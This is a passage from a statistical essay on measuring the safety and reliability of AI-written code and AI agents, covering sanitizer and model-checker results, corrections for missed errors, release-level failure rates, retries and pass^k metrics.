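| Ran at least one test | 614/3,967 = 15.5% | 43/995 = 4.3% |
| Passed all their tests | 14/764 = 1.8% | 27/748 = 3.6% |
| Failed at least one test | 600/3,203 = 18.7% | 16/247 = 6.5% |

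The first row makes both groups look safer than they are. About 40 percent of the compiled programs never ran a test, mostly because their tasks had no public tests, so the sanitizers could not have flagged them. The second row excludes these programs.

A chained score uses the third row, which covers only programs that passed every test. There the order reverses, and the human programs are twice as likely as the AI ones to have an alert. The difference is only about two standard errors, even before accounting for several programs attempting the same task. Of the programs that ran a test, 19 percent of the AI ones passed them all, compared with 75 percent of the human ones, so the few AI programs left in the comparison probably come from easier tasks.

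Mahmud and colleagues prefer a regression that adjusts for the share of tests each program passed and for similarities between programs written for the same task. In this regression, the odds of an alert (the number of programs with an alert divided by the number without) are 2.15 times as high for AI code as for human code, with a 95 percent interval from 1.52 to 3.03. They conclude that AI programs' higher rate of test failures does not fully explain the gap.

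That conclusion seems right for the programs as a whole. But the regression estimates a single ratio across all pass rates, and 98 percent of the AI alerts come from programs that failed a test, so the regression is weak evidence about code that a developer would keep. The 1.8 percent figure is more relevant to that code, although it also depends on the public tests, which supplied the inputs for both checks.

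Mahmud and colleagues also used ESBMC, a bounded model checker that needs no test inputs. It translates a program into a logical formula and searches for any input that would cause an error, following each loop for up to ten iterations in this study. Of the 4,962 programs that ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120. That is 120 of the 1,817 programs flagged by at least one method, an agreement of 0.07, where 1 means both flagged exactly the same programs.

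Part of the disagreement comes from ESBMC's limits. It reached a verdict on only 39.9 percent of the programs and timed out after 60 seconds on more than half of the rest. It also considers all inputs, including ones the task rules out. It flagged one Gemma program because subtracting 1 from a number would overflow if the number were the lowest its type can hold, a value no public test tried. It passed another whose counter overflows after about two billion loop iterations, because it follows only ten. The sanitizers found that overflow on three of eight tests.

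Even where ESBMC reached a verdict, it and the sanitizers hardly agree. Of 2,162 such programs that also ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 219. Both methods flagged 120 programs, slightly fewer than the 130 or so expected if their verdicts were independent. ESBMC also flagged human code somewhat more often than AI code, the opposite of the overall sanitizer result.

### Correcting for missed errors

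If a tester knows what share of unsafe programs the sanitizer catches, a simple calculation corrects for the rest. Model Y, in the earlier example, wrote 90 functional programs per 100 requests, and the sanitizer flagged 45 of them. Suppose it catches 70 percent of unsafe programs and raises no false alarms. The 45 alerts are then 70 percent of the true number, which is

45/0.70 ≈ 64

So about 19 of the 45 programs without an alert are also unsafe, which leaves about 26 safe. Counting those 19 as unsafe lowers the last conditional rate from 0.50 to 0.29 and the joint rate from 0.45 to 0.26.

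This is a special case of a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give it as

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the sensitivity is the share of unsafe programs that the sanitizer flags, and the specificity is the share of safe programs that it does not flag. With an observed share of 0.50, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 1, the true share is 0.71, or 64 of the 90 programs. The result depends strongly on the sensitivity:

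| Sensitivity | Unsafe programs | Unsafe without an alert | True joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 64 | 19 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 90 | 45 | 0 |

A sensitivity below 50 percent is impossible in this example, because it would imply more than 90 unsafe programs.

The assumption of no false alarms is reasonable for AddressSanitizer because, according to Clang's documentation, an apparent false alarm is most likely a real error. A few false alarms would hardly matter here, but they could matter a lot when alerts are rare. If the sanitizers in VulBench-CPP wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe programs, false alarms would account for about half of the 14 alerts among the AI-written programs that passed their tests.

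The sensitivity is much harder to establish. Edwards and colleagues say that perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula is the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity. A figure from another setting may not apply. The fuzzers triggered 34 percent of the bugs in Magma, but using that figure for model Y would give 133 unsafe programs out of 90. Magma's bugs came from mature, heavily tested software, so they are probably harder to trigger than a typical mistake in new code.

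An estimate of the sanitizer's sensitivity from all generated programs would probably be too high for the programs that pass the tests. Memory errors that crash a program or corrupt its output tend to make it fail the tests, so the errors left in passing programs are more often ones that the test inputs do not trigger.

The share of unsafe programs the sanitizer catches may also differ between models, which could reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each write 90 functional programs, and the sanitizer flags 30 of the first model's and 36 of the second's. If it catches half of the first model's unsafe programs and 80 percent of the second's, the first model wrote 60 unsafe programs and the second wrote 45.

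The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 90 independent programs, the observed share of 50 percent has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 raises this to 7.5 points. If the 70 percent is an estimate from 50 programs known to be unsafe, the standard error rises to 10 points.

### What stronger checks would change

Fuzzing the functional programs would raise the sanitizer check's sensitivity. If sensitivity rose from 70 to 90 percent for model Y, the check would flag 58 programs instead of 45, and the last conditional rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.36. The compilation and test rates would stay the same. Because longer fuzzing finds more errors, benchmarks would have to use the same amount of fuzzing for their rates to be comparable.

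Fuzzing is much less useful for finding wrong answers. In AutoPatchBench, Meta asked models to repair memory errors in C and C++ programs. About 60 percent of the bugs received a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash, but only 5 to 11 percent received one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and left the program in the same state as the human repair did.

Security experts then examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and rejected 39. The comparison caught 32 of those 39, a sensitivity of about 82 percent in this sample, and accepted all five good patches. An expert review like this is one way to estimate the sensitivity required for the correction.

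Another remedy is to use separate inputs for the security check. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) uses tasks from SecRepoBench, where code counts as secure if it compiles and a stored input that once crashed the software no longer triggers the sanitizer. Because this input doesn't come from the functional tests, weak tests don't also weaken the security check. But a single stored input checks for only one known error.

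Benchmarks with dedicated security checks report low rates of code that is both correct and secure. The best agent in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) writes such code for 23.8 percent of the 105 memory-safety tasks in C and C++, as judged by static and dynamic checks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, six agents pass the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but pass both those and the hidden security tests on only 16.4 to 25.1 percent. So between 18 and 34 percent of each agent's functional code is secure, whereas 98 percent of the functional AI programs in VulBench-CPP have no alert. The inputs explain only part of this gap, because the tasks in both security benchmarks are also built around real vulnerabilities.

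Stronger functional tests would lower the test rate and could raise or lower the sanitizer rate. Having a language model write more tests may not help much in detecting memory errors. *SAFuzz* (2026) reports that model-written tests reached excellent line coverage but failed to detect memory overflows and timeouts, and that on average 21 percent of the tests for each problem were invalid.

Formal checks such as ESBMC would remove the dependence on test inputs, but they add a third outcome, "undecided", which a chained score has no category for. In VulBench-CPP, ESBMC found an error in 2,058 of the 8,918 programs and none in about 1,500. The pass rate is 17 percent if undecided programs count as failures, 42 percent if they are excluded, and 77 percent if they count as passes. Excluding them also makes comparisons between human and model programs unfair, because ESBMC decided 59 percent of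 the human programs but only about a third of Gemma's and Qwen's. Restricting ESBMC to the inputs each task allows would remove reports of errors that cannot occur in practice, but ESBMC would still have to finish within the time limit.

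## From one change to a release of many changes

Users usually receive many changes to a program at once, combined in a release, and one memory error can be enough to let an attacker in. A release is therefore also a series system, with changes as its parts, and it is safe only if every change is safe.

### The safety of a whole release

Suppose that 99.5 percent of the changes a developer accepts are safe, and that unsafe changes occur independently. The probability that a release of 100 changes is safe is

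0.995^100 = 0.606

A release includes only changes that compile and pass their tests, so the rate to use is the share of those accepted changes that are safe. For a 95 percent chance that a release of 100 changes is safe, no more than about one accepted change in 2,000 can be unsafe. In VulBench-CPP, a dataset of human and AI-written C++ programs, 1.8 percent of the AI programs that passed their tests triggered a sanitizer alert. At that rate, a release of 100 changes would be free of alerts only 16 percent of the time.

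A small error in the estimated pass rate per change becomes a large error in the rate for the release. If a tester examines 1,000 changes and finds five unsafe ones, the estimated pass rate per change is 0.995, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9884 to 0.9984. For a release of 100 changes, the rate could be from 0.31 to 0.85.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, handle this uncertainty by averaging. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes n future tasks without a failure, which is θ^n if each task succeeds with probability θ. Since nobody knows θ exactly, they average θ^n over its possible values and give more weight to values that fit the test results. If every value of θ was equally plausible before the test, and 199 of 200 changes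 turned out to be safe, the average for 100 future changes is

(200 × 201)/(300 × 301) = 0.445

With 995 safe changes out of 1,000, the average is 0.564. The observed share is 0.995 in both cases, but the smaller test provides weaker evidence against a much lower rate.

Their full method also weights each kind of task by how often users request it, because a rate measured on one mix of tasks may not hold for another. The method assumes tasks are independent, so they exclude agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones. Changes to the same software may well depend on one another too.

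One source of dependence is that some projects are safer than others. Suppose that half of all projects have a safe rate of 0.999 per change and the other half 0.991. The average is still 0.995, but a release of 100 changes is safe with probability 0.905 in the first group and 0.405 in the second, which averages 0.655. Releases still contain 0.5 unsafe changes on average, but most of those changes now fall in the riskier projects, so more releases have none. Tasks of varying difficulty have the same effect on the stages of a benchmark.

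This gain occurs only if the safer changes are in different releases from the riskier ones. If every release contains 50 changes of each kind, the release rate is 0.999^50 × 0.991^50 = 0.605, and the gain disappears. In principle, dependence between changes could put the release rate anywhere from 0.50, if no release has more than one unsafe change, to 0.995, if unsafe changes always occur together.

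### Changes that are unsafe only together

Changes that are safe alone can be unsafe together, a possibility left out so far. Suppose a C program allocates a block of memory and never frees it. One change fixes the leak by freeing the block in the function that uses it. Another frees it in that function's caller. Either change works alone, but a release with both frees the same block twice, which is a memory error.

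The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of changes. A release of 100 changes has 4,950 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is unsafe together, and the pairs are independent, the release rate falls from 0.606 to 0.37. A release of 200 changes has 19,900 pairs, and its rate falls from 0.37 to 0.05. (Interactions can also help. If one change adds a length check, it may keep oversized input from reaching a faulty function in another.)

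The chain rule accounts for interactions between changes if the tester merges them one at a time and checks the whole program after each merge. The conditional rate for the tenth change is then the probability that the program is safe after the tenth merge, given that it was safe after each of the first nine. The product of these rates is the probability that the program is safe after every merge.

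OSS-Bench's bundles of about 100 PHP functions resemble small releases, but a bundle's test score can't be converted into a pass rate for single functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test score is 89.61, and the 100th root of 0.8961 is 0.9989, which would mean that about one edit in 900 is faulty. That calculation works only for the share of bundles that pass every test, whereas the score is the average share of tests passed. A score of 90 could mean one faulty function per bundle or ten, depending on how many tests each one breaks, so the rate per function could be 0.99 or 0.90.

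The edits in a bundle may also conflict, because the model wrote each function to fit the original code without seeing its other edits. Two functions that each work alone may fail together, and that failure cannot be attributed to either one by itself.

If Jiang and colleagues had reported the share of bundles that passed every test the original code passes, the root would be a reasonable estimate as long as interactions were rare. With 2 percent of functions faulty, about 13 percent of the bundles would pass everything. With 10 percent faulty, fewer than three bundles in 100,000 would. In that case, 1,000 runs would probably include no passing bundles and show only that the rate was low, so weak models would need smaller bundles.

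### Retries

A developer whose request fails can ask the model to try again. The retry works like a backup part, because the stage fails only if both attempts fail. If each attempt passes a stage 70 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, one retry raises the rate to

1 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.91

Now suppose half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The average is still 0.70, but one retry raises it only to 0.848. A task that fails the first time is probably hard, so the second attempt succeeds less than half the time. If the model could never pass 30 percent of the tasks and always passed the rest, a retry would not raise the average at all.

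The table compares the two cases for more attempts. It also gives the probability that every attempt succeeds. The difference between tasks has the opposite effect on this probability.

| Attempts | At least one passes, all tasks at 0.70 | At least one passes, tasks at 0.95 and 0.45 | Every attempt passes, all tasks at 0.70 | Every attempt passes, tasks at 0.95 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
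| 2 | 0.910 | 0.848 | 0.490 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.917 | 0.343 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.168 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.300 |

Retries are particularly valuable in a series system because they improve every part of it. If a release needs ten changes and each gets one attempt, the probability that all ten pass is 0.03. One retry for each change raises this to 0.39 if all tasks are equally hard, but only to 0.19 if the tasks are a random mix of easy and hard. Lowering each change's pass rate by six percentage points therefore halves the release's pass rate.

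Real models show the same limit. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, from the same starting point each time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7 percent of attempts. If every task were equally hard, at least one of the 20 attempts at a task would practically always succeed, but the model failed all 20 on about 11 percent of the tasks.

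A retry also requires someone to notice the failure. Li and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so nothing in the agent's reply revealed a problem. Trying again would not necessarily undo a refund to the wrong customer. A developer who relies on tests has the same difficulty with memory errors, because a program that passes the tests gives the developer no reason to request another program.

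### Success on every attempt

For some work, one success in several attempts is not good enough. A shop that uses an agent for customer service wants it to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

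choose(c, k) / choose(n, k)

By contrast, pass@k requires only one success among the k attempts.

For a single task with independent attempts, pass^k is the task's pass rate p raised to the power k. Benchmarks average p^k over many tasks, and this average is higher than the kth power of the average p unless every task has the same pass rate. For two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of p across tasks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs that fail on the same input.

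For larger k, the gap can be very wide. Yao and colleagues tested agents on requests to a simulated shop, with a language model playing the customer. The table gives their result for OpenAI's GPT-4o and three results from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Attempts, k | Average pass rate | Average to the power k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | about 61% | 1.9% | about 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.50% | 0.03% | 47.53% |
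| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.37% | 0.001% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.70% | 0.0002% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and succeeded on 36 percent of its attempts at the others. Kimi-K3's results are less consistent from one attempt to the next, and it trails Claude Opus 5 by nine points on a single attempt and by 30 points on pass^20, the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts. The average pass rate alone would not show this difference in consistency.

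The estimate for one task can be very unstable, however. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which yields a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true pass rate is 0.80, that chance is 0.80^8, or 16.8 percent. With ten trials, the formula can give only four values: 100 percent for ten successes, 20 percent for nine, 2.2 percent for eight, and zero for fewer. These values average 16.8 percent over many repetitions of the experiment, so the estimator is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

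Pass^k measures how often a model completes the same task k times in a row. A release of k changes usually consists of different tasks, so a high pass^k does not mean that the release will succeed. The chance of completing k unrelated tasks is the average pass rate raised to the power k. If someone picked 20 of the 507 tasks at random, Claude Opus 5 would complete all of them about 0.03 percent of the time, although it can complete nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row.

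### Do correlated errors make long tasks harder?

The same calculation applies to an agent working on a long task, with steps in place of changes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and that this lowers the success rate below the product for independent steps. That would be the reverse of what happens in a series system with associated parts.

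The claim does not hold in general. Suppose a task has ten steps and each fails with probability 0.1. If the steps are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. If they are perfectly correlated, they either all succeed or all fail, so the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9.

Khanal and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of success:

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

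Here T is the number of steps, ε is the failure rate per step, and ρε² is the covariance between failures at any two steps. For the perfectly correlated example, the covariance is 0.09 and the bound is exp(−5.05), or about 0.006, but the true probability is 0.9.

The derivation starts from a correct observation, that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. But it leaves the average at one failure per run. A higher variance around the same average usually means that the failures fall in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with none. (Success can fall below the product even when every pair of steps is positively correlated, as in the earlier example of ten programs and three stages, but this takes an unusual pattern of failures.)

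Their experiment is valuable apart from this argument. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models completed 23,392 runs, some with a notepad for the agent and some without. Without the notepad, average success was 76.3 percent on short tasks, 59.8 percent on medium, 50.5 percent on long and 52.1 percent on very long ones.

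To show that success falls faster than independence predicts, they assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, so the prediction is the short-task rate to the fourth power. They give Qwen3 30B as an example, with a prediction of 33.0 percent and an actual rate of 22.2 percent. The same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Actual rate on long tasks |
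|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

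Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, though several of the differences are within sampling error. On medium tasks, with twice as many steps assumed, six models did worse than predicted, one of them by only about 0.2 points. The assumed step counts are rough. For example, some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions.

Where success falls faster than predicted, a simpler explanation is that each step is more likely to fail in a longer task. If steps fail independently, and a short task takes 5 steps and a long one 20, Qwen3 30B's results imply that each step fails 5.4 percent of the time on short tasks and 7.2 percent on long ones. This increase is plausible because the longer tasks involve more files and more complicated requirements. The limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per run may also have ended more of the long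 runs.

Khanal and colleagues treat early failures as direct evidence of correlation. With GLM-4.5 Air, 1 percent of runs on short tasks ended before the agent finished the first part of the task, compared with 25 percent on very long tasks. But the first part comes before most errors have had time to accumulate, so harder steps in the longer tasks would explain this pattern at least as well.

They also recommend dividing long tasks into short segments, and suggest that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8 percent towards its short-task rate of 92.9 percent. However, an agent that has to complete four independent segments would succeed with probability 0.929^4 = 0.745, which is lower than the present rate. Dividing the task helps if someone can check each segment and repeat the failed ones. One independent retry for each failed segment would raise the probability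 to 0.98.

### Errors after errors

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the formula p^N for N steps only as a baseline. With a success rate of 0.99 per step, it falls below one half at 69 steps. They point out that dependence can put the true rate well above or below this figure, and that an agent may recover from an error. Their general formula is the chain rule:

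P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ1) × (1 − λ2) × ... × (1 − λN)

where λt is the probability that the first failure occurs at step t, given that none has occurred before.

Khanal and colleagues are probably right that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Wang and colleagues report that edits by a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of this difference, since they cause both the first failure and the next. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence. They inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work, and the model's later accuracy fell.

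Errors that follow other errors cannot reduce the chance of a run with no errors. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of error at each of ten steps until its first error, and gets every step wrong after that. The probability of ten correct steps is 0.95^10 = 0.60. The unconditional success rates fall from 0.95 at the first step to 0.60 at the tenth, and their product is 0.06 because the first error also lowers the success rate of every later step.

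If a task can survive a mistake that the agent corrects in time, errors that persist do lower the success rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing. After 100 steps, about 10 percent of runs have not failed if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60 percent if they have a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step. The rates are invented, but they show how much success can depend on recovery.

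Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it.

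The sample leaves out every run in which a recovery led to success, so it does not show that agents never recover. Claude, a language model, classified the runs, and the researchers have not yet compared its judgments with those of human annotators on the same questions. Still, the results suggest why retries may be far from independent. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.
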